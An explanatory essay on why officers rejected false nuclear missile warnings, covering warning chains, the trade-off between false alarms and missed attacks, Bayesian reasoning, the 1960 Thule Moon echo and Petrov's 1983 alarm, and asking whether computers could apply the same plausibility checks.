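# Why people rejected false nuclear warnings, and whether machines could make the same checks

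## How a missile warning is judged true or false

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that warns a government of an incoming nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, and both systems have reported attacks that were not happening. In several cases the report met the written conditions for raising the alarm, but the people on duty rejected it because of facts the conditions left out. In some cases the reported attack made no strategic sense, or one sensor showed missiles where another showed none. In others the equipment was too new to trust, or the expected confirmation never came.

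Whether a written rule or a computer program could make the same checks depends on what those checks were and how much time a warning leaves for them.

### From the sensor to the president

Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile launch, by the heat of the engine plume, and computers compare the plume with those recorded from earlier launches. Ground radars track the missiles themselves several minutes later, once they have risen into view. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this pairing of satellites and radars a fundamental feature of the American design. Seeking confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physical effects is known as dual phenomenology.

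The data go to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. They also go to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the command in charge of the nuclear forces (Strategic Air Command in 1980, Strategic Command today). *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens anyone the command protects, and notification means passing the result on.

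When the data are ambiguous, the command posts confer. In 1980 the procedure had three levels. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order early steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would add the President. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 display conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 over detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

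In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the nuclear-policy scholar Blair (2019) described the modern American chain of decisions for a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plumes and sends the data to the command posts |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence: no, medium or high |
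| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the President and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The President deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The President gives an order, and the Pentagon checks his identity and transmits it |
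| 20 to 22 | Missile crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In this timeline, the President is already on the line before the radars detect anything. Confirmation from the second kind of sensor comes during the deliberation, if at all. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that a signal must pass the two-sensor test before officials assess it as a viable threat. The two accounts are consistent if the early call to the President rests on a provisional judgement.

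Estimates differ on how much of the half hour the President would get. Blair's figures leave about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts put it at less than ten minutes, while NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, gives two or three at most.

Submarine missiles leave less time for the whole sequence. One launched from well forward can reach US territory in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The 1980 system partly allowed for this by sending data from the radar built to detect submarine missiles straight to all four main command posts, without waiting for NORAD to process them. But in Blair's chain, ten minutes pass between the President's decision and the departure of the last ICBM, so with a 15-minute flight the President would have to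 decide by minute five, at about the time when staff are first trying to reach him. This calculation is rough, because the earliest submarine missiles might hit radars and command posts instead of silos. The deadline would then be the last moment at which anyone could still give an order.

### Why launch on warning makes the minutes matter

A government that planned to wait would not have to meet most of these deadlines. It could "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out that this gives leaders more time to understand events and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, but that it also means accepting nuclear explosions on the country's own soil before retaliating.

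The deadlines come from launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The option exists mainly because of missiles in silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if they have enough notice, but silos are fixed in place, so a large attack may destroy many of their missiles unless they are launched before it lands. Chambers and colleagues note that successive US administrations have kept this option while maintaining a policy of not relying on it.

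They also defend it on the grounds that an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to strike first. They judge the probability of a massive launch on a false warning to be extremely low, partly because staff have correctly identified every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that record depended on human judgement, so it is weak evidence about a system that left the judgement out. Critics reply that the short timeline makes the risk of a mistaken decision unacceptably high.

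Launch on warning also makes it risky to wait for more evidence. An officer who holds back a report for six minutes while waiting for radar data does no harm if the warning is false, but if it is true, the President loses six minutes of decision time, which may be nearly all the time available.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A formal alert criterion is a written or programmed condition that, once met, requires someone to issue a warning or take an alert step. An example would be "three or more launches from a known missile field within a minute." A contextual cue is a fact outside the sensor's signal that bears on whether the warning is true, such as the state of relations between the two countries. A plausibility check tests the warning against contextual cues before anyone acts on it.

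Chambers and colleagues write that, under American procedure, analysts already consider the international situation when they judge how likely a warning is to be accurate. They report that during the Cold War much of this context came from daily tracking of an adversary's routine nuclear behaviour, and that this tracking has since declined.

A warning can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack. A missed attack is a real attack that nobody reports or that someone dismisses. Neither is quite the same as a sensor error. In October 1979, an American radar detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. But in March 1980, sensors detected four real missiles that Soviet forces had fired in a training exercise. One of them produced an unusual projection of the area under threat, which was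 enough to prompt a threat assessment conference even though there was no attack.

Adjusting a system to make one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Suppose a satellite issues a warning whenever a hot spot passes a certain brightness. Raising that threshold reduces false warnings from reflected sunlight, but the satellite may then miss a dim missile. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, wrote that launch on warning needs some degree of certainty in detecting an attack and near certainty about who the attacker is. It also needs an extremely small chance of false warning, and he noted that the two requirements "work against each other". According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate the potential for them.

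Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but one broken sensor can then hide an attack. Turner added that when several sensors respond to the same event, a computer has to work out that their signals belong together, and mistakes in that matching can considerably raise the rate of false warnings.

The right threshold for a warning depends on the action it would trigger. Turner proposed graded warnings. A low-level warning would put forces on alert, an intermediate one would send bombers into the air, and only the highest would trigger a launch on warning. Each level could tolerate a different rate of error. He also doubted that raising the chance of detecting an attack from 95 to 99 percent would add much deterrence, because a state prepared to attack at those odds would probably attack even if detection were certain. If he was right, designers of a system that triggers launches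 can accept slightly lower sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Modern practice varies with the stakes. The 2011 instruction accepts more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at troops in a war zone in exchange for speed, but it requires strategic warning to be unambiguous. In peacetime, operators in the regional units that report these short-range missiles must take two separate actions before releasing a report, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis or war. A safeguard against mistaken reports can therefore weaken when people are most ready to believe them. If a real launch meets the release criteria and an operator does not release the report, the instruction counts this as a "mission failure", and its definition makes no allowance for the operator's reasons.

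### Four cues

The facts that people have used to reject false warnings fall into four groups, and each can mislead.

A reported attack makes strategic sense if an enemy could hope to gain something from it. A single missile heading for a fishing port, in the week when the two governments are signing a trade treaty, would make little strategic sense. This cue can mislead because it relies on a guess about how the enemy reasons, and an enemy might have a purpose for a small opening strike that nobody on duty has thought of.

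Checking whether sensors agree means comparing readings available at the same time. For example, a satellite may report twenty launches while the radar that should have the missiles in view by now detects nothing. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the sensors have nothing in common. If both sets of data pass through one computer, a fault in that computer can make several supposedly independent checks wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

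A warning system's record is its history of being right or wrong. If a radar has falsely reported an attack on each of the last three frosty mornings, its report of another on the fourth is probably false too. A newly installed system has hardly any record, which is a reason to distrust its reports in general but does not show that any particular one is false.

Expected confirmation is evidence that should appear if the warning is true. For example, if the computer predicts an impact on a coastal base at 6:10 and the base answers its telephone at 6:15, the warning was probably false. This cue can be the most decisive, but it is also the slowest. A commander who waits for the predicted impact gives up the option of launching on warning, before the incoming missiles land.

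### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine evidence of such different kinds. Its odds form is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, before the warning arrived. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds of attack given the evidence. A likelihood ratio above one raises the odds of attack, and a ratio below one lowers them. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* applies this rule to the odds of imminent attack against no imminent attack.

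Of the four cues, a calm international situation lowers the prior odds in the formula, and the other three affect likelihood ratios. The shape of the reported attack matters because a warning of a single missile is improbable if the enemy has begun a war, but much less so if a component has failed. A system's record of false alarms matters because a warning that often appears without an attack is poor evidence of one. Readings from other sensors, and whether confirmation arrives, supply further ratios.

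These ratios can be applied one after another. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes the procedure for radar, where the posterior from one measurement becomes the prior for the next. The second ratio has to account for anything the two measurements share. For example, two displays fed by the same faulty processor amount to little more than one piece of evidence, no matter how many people are looking at them.

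The formula also shows why a sensor's stated confidence is not the probability of an attack. Radar engineers measure the probability of detection, the chance that the radar registers a target if one is there. A commander needs the reverse, the chance that a target is there if the radar has registered one. Calculating the second from the first requires a false-alarm rate and a prior, and the sensor's signal contains neither. When a computer attaches "high confidence" to a satellite detection, the label may mean only that the signal closely matches the pattern of a launch, which reflected sunlight can sometimes match too. If attacks are rare enough, almost all warnings will be false, even from a system that would detect almost every attack. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes operators more likely to mistake the label for the probability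 of an attack.

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior or the likelihood ratio. The need to assume a prior has long been controversial among users of the method, and there is no history of nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate one. The likelihood ratio is also uncertain because, as Turner observed, engineers can run only limited tests on a tactical warning system and must infer from them how it would perform in a real attack.

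Deciding what to do takes more than the posterior odds. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats issuing an alert as a separate decision, in which an analyst weighs the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed event. Odds high enough to justify sending crews to their aircraft might be far too low to justify a launch.

### Three kinds of refusal

Accounts of nuclear close calls often say that somebody "refused", and the word covers three different acts.

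An officer who declines to report a warning as real is making a judgement of fact, as Stanislav Petrov did at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983. Superiors can disagree, but they may have little other evidence if the officer's report is their main source.

A commander deciding whether to raise an alert has to consider more than the probability of attack, because it can be reasonable to take a minor precaution even when a warning is probably false. Hart and Goldwater used this reasoning to defend starting bomber engines in response to false data. They argued that the bombers would have very few minutes to escape a real attack, and that starting the engines commits nobody to a nuclear mission. They recommended that the United States keep the job of judging whether an attack is under way separate from the job of responding to it.

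Finally, a crew can refuse an order to fire. The crew has to judge whether the order is genuine and whether it came from someone with the authority to give it, and authentication codes can only partly establish this. Blair mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Refusal can stop a launch based on a false warning, but it can also stop retaliation for a real attack. The crew has usually seen none of the sensor data, so it must decide based on the order itself or what it knows of the crisis.

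## The Moon echo at Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, detected echoes from the rising Moon, and NORAD's command centre in Colorado received an alarm at the highest level then in use. In popular accounts, a computer reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and officers dismissed the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. But according to the official history, the warning was dismissed because the computer never predicted where any missile would land.

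### A station a few days old

Thule was the first of three stations in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the US Air Force ordered weeks after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, four fixed search antennas, each wider than a football field is long, sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer would use the missile's position, course and speed to estimate its path and forecast the point of impact to within a 300-mile radius. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, the system could give NORAD a rough count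 of the warheads and the approximate time and area of impact, with a minimum warning of close to 15 minutes.

The original design also included tracking radars, which would lock onto individual objects to reduce false alarms and improve impact forecasts. But money ran short, and Thule opened without one. Builders started on its single tracker that October and finished in July 1961.

NORAD's historical summary for early 1961 dates Thule's initial operation to 30 September 1960, and Ray dates it to 1 October. The contractor still had to finish calibrating and testing the equipment, and fully automatic operation began only at the end of January 1961. When the alarm came, the station had been operating for less than a week and lacked the component meant to screen out false alarms.

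### How the Moon resembled a missile

A radar measures distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the edge of Thule's range, about 2,500 nautical miles, takes roughly 0.03 seconds to return. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. A simple receiver matches each echo to the latest pulse, so a very distant object can appear close.

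Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 37 milliseconds (an invented figure). A Moon echo that takes 2,600 milliseconds to return arrives 10 milliseconds after the latest pulse, so the receiver places the object about 1,500 kilometres away. This would explain why the echoes looked "exactly the same" as those from much nearer missiles, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*.

The Moon moved between the radar fans much more slowly than a missile would. Ray writes that it entered the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one. A long-range missile climbing at a few kilometres per second would cover that gap in a minute or two. The Moon's slow movement probably explains why the computer produced no impact predictions, though Ray does not give the cause.

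### What the 99.9 percent measured

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the radar signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent," but does not explain who calculated the figure or from what. Ray, who had access to the contractor's final report, mentions only "alarm level five" and gives no percentage. A much later popular article, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, takes level five to mean near-certainty. The 99.9 percent figure most likely described the top alarm level rather than a probability the computer calculated from that evening's echoes.

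Even if the computer did calculate the figure, it could have been the probability that the echoes came from solid objects rather than electrical noise, not the probability of an attack. In that case it may have been correct, because the Moon is a solid object. Converting it into a probability of attack would have required a prior estimate of how likely an attack was.

According to Ray, planners expected the search and tracking radars together to have a "99 per cent detection capability" against a missile raid. That figure is the chance that the radars would detect a raid, not the chance that an attack was under way, and it depended on tracking radars that Thule did not yet have.

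### Why the staff rejected the warning

Later accounts give at least five reasons why the people on duty doubted the alarm, but only one is well supported as a reason they used. According to Ray, NORAD personnel treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. Time's *Actuals*, a Kennedy-era report on a television re-creation of the incident, agrees and adds that the computers showed no point of origin for the objects.

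| Reason for doubt | Was it true that day? | Who says the staff used it? |
|---|---|---|
| No predicted impact point | Yes | Ray; Time |
| System only days old | Yes | No official history |
| Khrushchev in New York | Yes | Today I Found Out |
| Range did not fit | The Moon was far out of range, but the displayed range is uncertain | Today I Found Out |
| More missiles than the Soviet Union had | Depends on the count and the intelligence estimate | Today I Found Out |

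Today I Found Out is a weak source for the last three. It places the acting commander in NORAD's underground headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain, but Ray puts the operations centre at that time in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. It also says the stations in Alaska and England failed to confirm the attack, but they opened in 1961 and 1963, so NORAD had no second BMEWS station to consult on the night of the alarm.

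The argument from the size of the Soviet arsenal depends on how many missiles the radar reported, and accounts differ widely. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper article published little more than a year after the incident, mentions a single missile. Time reports more than a hundred objects, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles, and Today I Found Out reports nearly a thousand.

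Today I Found Out compares its total with four known Soviet ICBMs, a figure that may partly reflect hindsight. According to Ray, when the Air Force was planning BMEWS, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 by 1960. An officer who believed that estimate would have found a raid of a thousand missiles absurd, but not a raid of a hundred.

The staff had grounds to distrust a new radar in the Arctic, as Petrov would later distrust a new satellite system. Wainstein and colleagues describe a 1958 test of the DEW Line, an earlier chain of radars built to detect bombers. The alarm on one type of radar went off about 9,750 times, and assessors judged only 14 percent of them genuine. Another type produced up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. That experience would have made a false alarm at Thule easier to recognise, but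 operators who distrust a radar may also dismiss a real attack.

### Calm or panic

The accounts also disagree about how alarmed people were. Ray describes staff who treated the alarm as false, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says they quickly understood the mistake. But Time's profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer credited with BMEWS, describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. In the profile, somebody telephones Holmes at home, and he realises from the description that the radar has detected the Moon. Time's report on the television programme says officers considered whether to advise Washington to retaliate.

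The most alarming version appears in *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a chronology by the Danish peace organisation Det danske Fredsakademi. It quotes a popular book in which aircraft take off, crews fuel missiles, and an officer recalls that "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons." But the book calls the radar White Alice, the name of a communications network in Alaska.

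Ray's account is the best documented, although a military command has reason to make its own conduct sound orderly. The calm and tense accounts may also describe different places. Officers in Colorado could see that there were no impact predictions, while bomber crews elsewhere may have known only that an alarm had come in.

People also had more room for error than they would with missiles on constant alert. Wainstein and colleagues note that the Air Force could recall bombers launched on an ambiguous warning, but not missiles. The newspaper article, which is mainly about a later false alarm, estimates that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the warning before giving the bombers a final order to proceed.

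### How much Khrushchev's visit proved

Khrushchev was in New York for a session of the United Nations General Assembly. If NORAD officers considered this, they could reasonably have doubted that the Soviet Union had planned an attack, because he was unlikely to order one while he was within reach of American retaliation and perhaps of his own missiles.

That inference assumes Khrushchev controlled the decision and valued his own survival. It is much weaker evidence against an accidental launch, or an attack by officers acting without orders. In a coup, his absence could even make an attack more likely, since conspirators may prefer to act while the leader is abroad. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him four years later while he was on holiday, though without a war. An attacker who knew that Americans found the visit reassuring could also have used it as cover.

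The number of missiles also affects how much weight Khrushchev's visit deserves as evidence. A single missile could plausibly be an accident, so his whereabouts would do little to show whether it was real. A hundred missiles would almost certainly mean a deliberate attack, and his visit is good evidence against one.

But Khrushchev's visit could not have outweighed a genuine 99.9 percent probability of attack, which corresponds to odds of 999 to 1. If his presence cut those odds by a factor of twenty, they would still be about 50 to 1, or 98 percent. Anyone who rejected the warning because of the visit must already have thought the true probability was far lower than 99.9 percent.

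The computer could not have used this cue because it received measurements of direction, distance, elevation, course and speed, but no political information. Programmers could have added an entry for the Soviet leader's location, but they would have had to foresee that it might matter, and somebody would have had to keep it current and decide in advance how much weight to give it. An officer who read the newspapers could notice the visit's relevance on the night.

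### The explanation missing from the list

In 1957 the Air Force required BMEWS to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The designers had therefore considered some natural causes of misleading echoes, but not the Moon.

The Moon echo was foreseeable because the Navy was already bouncing radio signals off the Moon, but nobody had applied that knowledge to the missile-warning radar. The New York Times (1960) reported in January of that year that the Navy had used this method to send a photograph and messages between Washington and Hawaii. The method grew out of a discovery at the Naval Research Laboratory in 1951.

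A program that chooses from a fixed list of explanations can become very confident in a wrong one if the right one is missing. The following example uses invented numbers for a strong, lasting echo low over the horizon. Each explanation's weight is how common it is multiplied by how often it would produce such an echo. Its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the explanations on the list.

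| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of this echo | Weight | Probability without the Moon | Probability with the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00005 | 99.9% | 1% |
| Meteor or atmospheric effect | Nearly 1 | 1 in 20 million | 0.00000005 | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Rising Moon | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 | Not listed | 99% |

The echo is the same in both cases. Without the Moon on the list, the probability of an attack comes out at 99.9 percent, even though an attack was very unlikely to begin with, because meteors and atmospheric effects explain the echo so badly. The probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so a missing explanation's share goes to the ones that remain. Ray does not explain how BMEWS set its alarm levels, so this example illustrates the problem and does not reconstruct the actual program.

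Designers could add a catch-all entry for "something else." If they gave it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of producing the echo, the probability of attack would fall from 99.9 to about 83 percent. But they would have to guess both numbers, because nobody can measure how often an unknown cause occurs or what its echo looks like. A better sensor would not help, since a clearer echo from the Moon would still match nothing on the list except an attack.

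People could treat the missing impact predictions as evidence against an attack without knowing the real cause of the warning. In Time's account of the broadcast, the NORAD commander decided there was no attack, and investigators later traced the echoes to the Moon.

The absence of impact predictions was still weaker evidence than it would have been from a mature system. Suppose false alarms never produce such predictions. If a well-tested station would produce them in 95 of 100 real attacks, their absence divides the odds of attack by 20. If an uncalibrated station would produce them in only 50 of 100, their absence halves the odds.

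Unlike Khrushchev's whereabouts, this cue was already available to the computer. The computer that raised the alarm was also supposed to forecast the impacts, so its programmers could have made it withhold level five until it had calculated at least one impact. But if the forecasting part had failed during a real attack, the computer would then have given a lower alarm.

### The fix and the next false alarms

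Engineers had a fix within a few weeks, according to Wright. Ray describes it as a permanent modification that kept echoes from the Moon out of the computer. The change addressed only these echoes, which, according to Military Wiki, the equipment recognised by their delay of about 2.5 seconds.

More false alarms soon followed. Some came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from signal generators technicians used to service the receivers. These registered in only one fan, and NORAD staff did not overreact. Engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments began setting off alarms in both fans, so a rule that ignored single-fan signals would not have stopped them. Another modification in July 1961 dealt with the satellites.

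Engineers made each of these repairs after a false alarm had exposed the problem. In 1964, NORAD was still asking for improvements that would make BMEWS a "high-credence, high-confidence system." Wright is concerned about causes so rare that they have not yet occurred, which engineers have had no chance to discover this way.

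## Petrov's reasons at Serpukhov-15, September 1983

At Thule, the computer never predicted an impact, which gave NORAD staff a reason to doubt the alarm. The false alarm at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre south of Moscow, had no such omission. On 26 September 1983 the computer reported five American missiles and gave the report its highest reliability rating. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he gave several reasons, but some of them could have given him little evidence in the few minutes before he decided.

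### From the first alarm to the report

Serpukhov-15 controlled the satellites of Oko ("eye"), a system for detecting missile launches in the United States. History News Network describes Petrov as the centre's deputy chief for combat algorithms, an engineer who wrote computer code. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, he was covering for a sick colleague that night.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch." Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest." A minute later it reported a second launch, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike." Most accounts give five launches in all, but the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, which draws on a different interview, counts five after the first.

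Petrov told the Associated Press that his crew were close to panic (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). They still tested the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Operators also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov then telephoned the command centre above his own and reported a false alarm.

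Petrov made his decision less than five minutes after the alert began, according to *I Had A Funny Feeling in My Gut*, a Washington Post interview (Hoffman, 1999). He told the Russian news agency TASS that it took two minutes. He then waited to find out whether he was right. After 23 minutes, when the first warheads should already have landed, nothing had happened.

### How sunlight passed for a missile launch

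The Oko satellites watched the edge of the Earth, whereas American warning satellites look down on its whole visible face. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that, from Oko's angle, a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against the black of space. The atmosphere would absorb much of the sunlight reflected from clouds or snow, because that light would take a long, slanting path through it to reach the sensor.

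This view required an unusual orbit. Oko satellites followed a Molniya orbit, a long, narrow ellipse that passed close to the Earth over the Southern Hemisphere and rose nearly a tenth of the way to the Moon over the Northern Hemisphere. A satellite in this orbit moves slowest when it is farthest from the Earth, so each one spent much of its time high above northern Europe, with the American missile fields at the edge of its view.

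Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the geometry of that night. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the Sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but at a grazing angle, near the autumn equinox, high clouds could reflect a concentrated beam straight at the satellite. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. As one cloud after another reflected sunlight at the satellite, the number of launches the system reported rose from one to five.

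Forden and colleagues call their cloud explanation a "guess," but it fits what is known of the official inquiry. According to Podvig, a commission reporting to the Soviet defence minister reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The grazing view, meant to keep out reflected sunlight, had made this reflection far brighter. As with the Moon at Thule, the program had no explanation on its list that fitted the signal better than an attack.

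Programmers then rewrote the part of the software that was supposed to filter out reflections. The following year the Soviet Union apparently also began using a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator, to watch the same missile fields from a second angle. A reflection that dazzled one satellite would miss the other.

This makes it hard to accept Chatham House's claim that Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first. A reflection that depends on one precise alignment should not appear from several directions at once. If other satellites had detected the same five launches, that would have been strong evidence of an attack. More likely, the claim is mistaken, or the matching readings were copies of one satellite's data.

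### What stood between Petrov and a launch

Two of the BBC's claims about Petrov are doubtful: that he decided not to report the launches, and that retaliation would have been almost certain if he had.

Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself. He told Hoffman that a report of a single launch did not usually go straight to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command, but that these reports came so fast that an alert had gone there automatically before he could judge them. Podvig agrees that the alarm probably went up the whole chain automatically. When Petrov telephoned his superiors, they already had the warning, and he gave them his assessment of it.

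Between him and a launch order, Podvig describes the following levels.

| Level | What it did with a warning |
|---|---|
| Serpukhov-15 | Ran the satellites and passed on their data |
| Early-warning army | Added its own assessment; also commanded the units that ran the radars |
| Air Defence Forces | Communicated any warning to the General Staff |
| General Staff | Validated the alarm and called the leadership |
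| Political and military leaders | Could issue a "preliminary command," and later a launch order |

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels through which such an order could pass, but it did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate.

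That sequence reflects a policy of riding out an attack. Podvig gives several reasons why Soviet planners preferred this policy to launching on warning. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and only a small part of the Soviet force had to survive. The Soviet Union also had no radars far beyond its borders, so confirmation would have come very late. In the early 1980s the armed forces began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but even then only after the first explosions.

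Blair (2014) disagrees, writing that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, but the policy he describes drew on both satellites and ground radars. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars before retaliating. The three disagree about doctrine, but none describes a launch on satellite data alone. Podvig's account is the most detailed, though he acknowledges that it rests mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any documents are available.

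Higher command posts had also caught false alarms before. In January 1978, while showing the equipment to a visiting Communist Party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Warning of a simulated missile attack from China reached every command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979 a computer treated a stored American missile trajectory, kept for calibration, as a real missile. Neither event activated the procedure for retaliation.

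Podvig concludes that others would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false and that accounts of its danger are "somewhat exaggerated." If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the worst likely result was a preliminary command, which would have removed a physical barrier to launching nuclear weapons at a very tense time. His report that the alarm was false therefore mattered, even if it did not by itself prevent a war.

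Sources also disagree about whether Petrov was supposed to judge the alarm. Hoffman writes that Petrov's role was to evaluate the data. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Russian research institute, says his duty was only to report, and that the centre above his was responsible for analysis. Petrov told the BBC that the rules required him to base his decision on the computer's readout, which would mean he was supposed to judge the alarm, but only from that evidence.

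### How his explanations changed

Petrov gave interviews for more than fifteen years, and the reasons he stressed were not always the same.

| Reason for doubt | Hoffman, 1999 | BBC, 2013 | Los Angeles Times, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few | Yes | No | No |
| The satellite system was new or unreliable | Yes | No | Yes, compared with radar |
| The alert was suspiciously clear | No | Yes | No |
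| Operators had registered no missiles | No | Yes | No |
| Ground radar showed nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

A reason may be missing from an article only because a journalist cut it. Even so, the table gives reason not to treat any one interview as a record of what Petrov was thinking that night.

PIR Center takes such changes as a sign that Petrov embellished the story. It points out that in some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use the visual operators' reports, while in others he said their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide. These versions are compatible, since he could have used the reports despite the rules. The article makes a better case on side issues. Petrov described a dummy red button at the control post, but a retired general, Vasily Lata, denied that the site ever had one. Petrov also gave different reasons for leaving the army. None of this affects the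 central facts, because his commander, General Yury Votintsev, was the first to reveal the incident.

It is also uncertain whether Petrov thought about the risk of starting a nuclear war. In a film about the incident, he speaks of not wanting that responsibility. He told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." If so, his reasons should be judged by whether they were relevant to the reliability of that information.

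### Five missiles were too few

"When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Petrov told Hoffman. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive and meant to overwhelm Soviet defences in a single stroke. Five missiles could do little damage and would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had.

This is good evidence, but one of its weaknesses is timing. A large attack might begin with a few detected launches, so a count of five in the first minute is less reassuring than a count that has stayed at five for several minutes. Petrov called within two to five minutes, when the count had only recently stopped rising.

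Another is that Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike, a sudden attack on the people and command posts needed to order retaliation. Such a strike could use far fewer missiles than an attack on a thousand silos. But missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice, because they take about half an hour to arrive and the Soviet Union had satellites to detect them.

The low count was evidence mainly against a deliberate attack, as Khrushchev's presence in New York had been in 1960. It also made waiting less dangerous. Five missiles launched by accident would have been real, but the Soviet Union would still have had good reason not to retaliate against so few. Podvig cites a Soviet designer's view that the leadership might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

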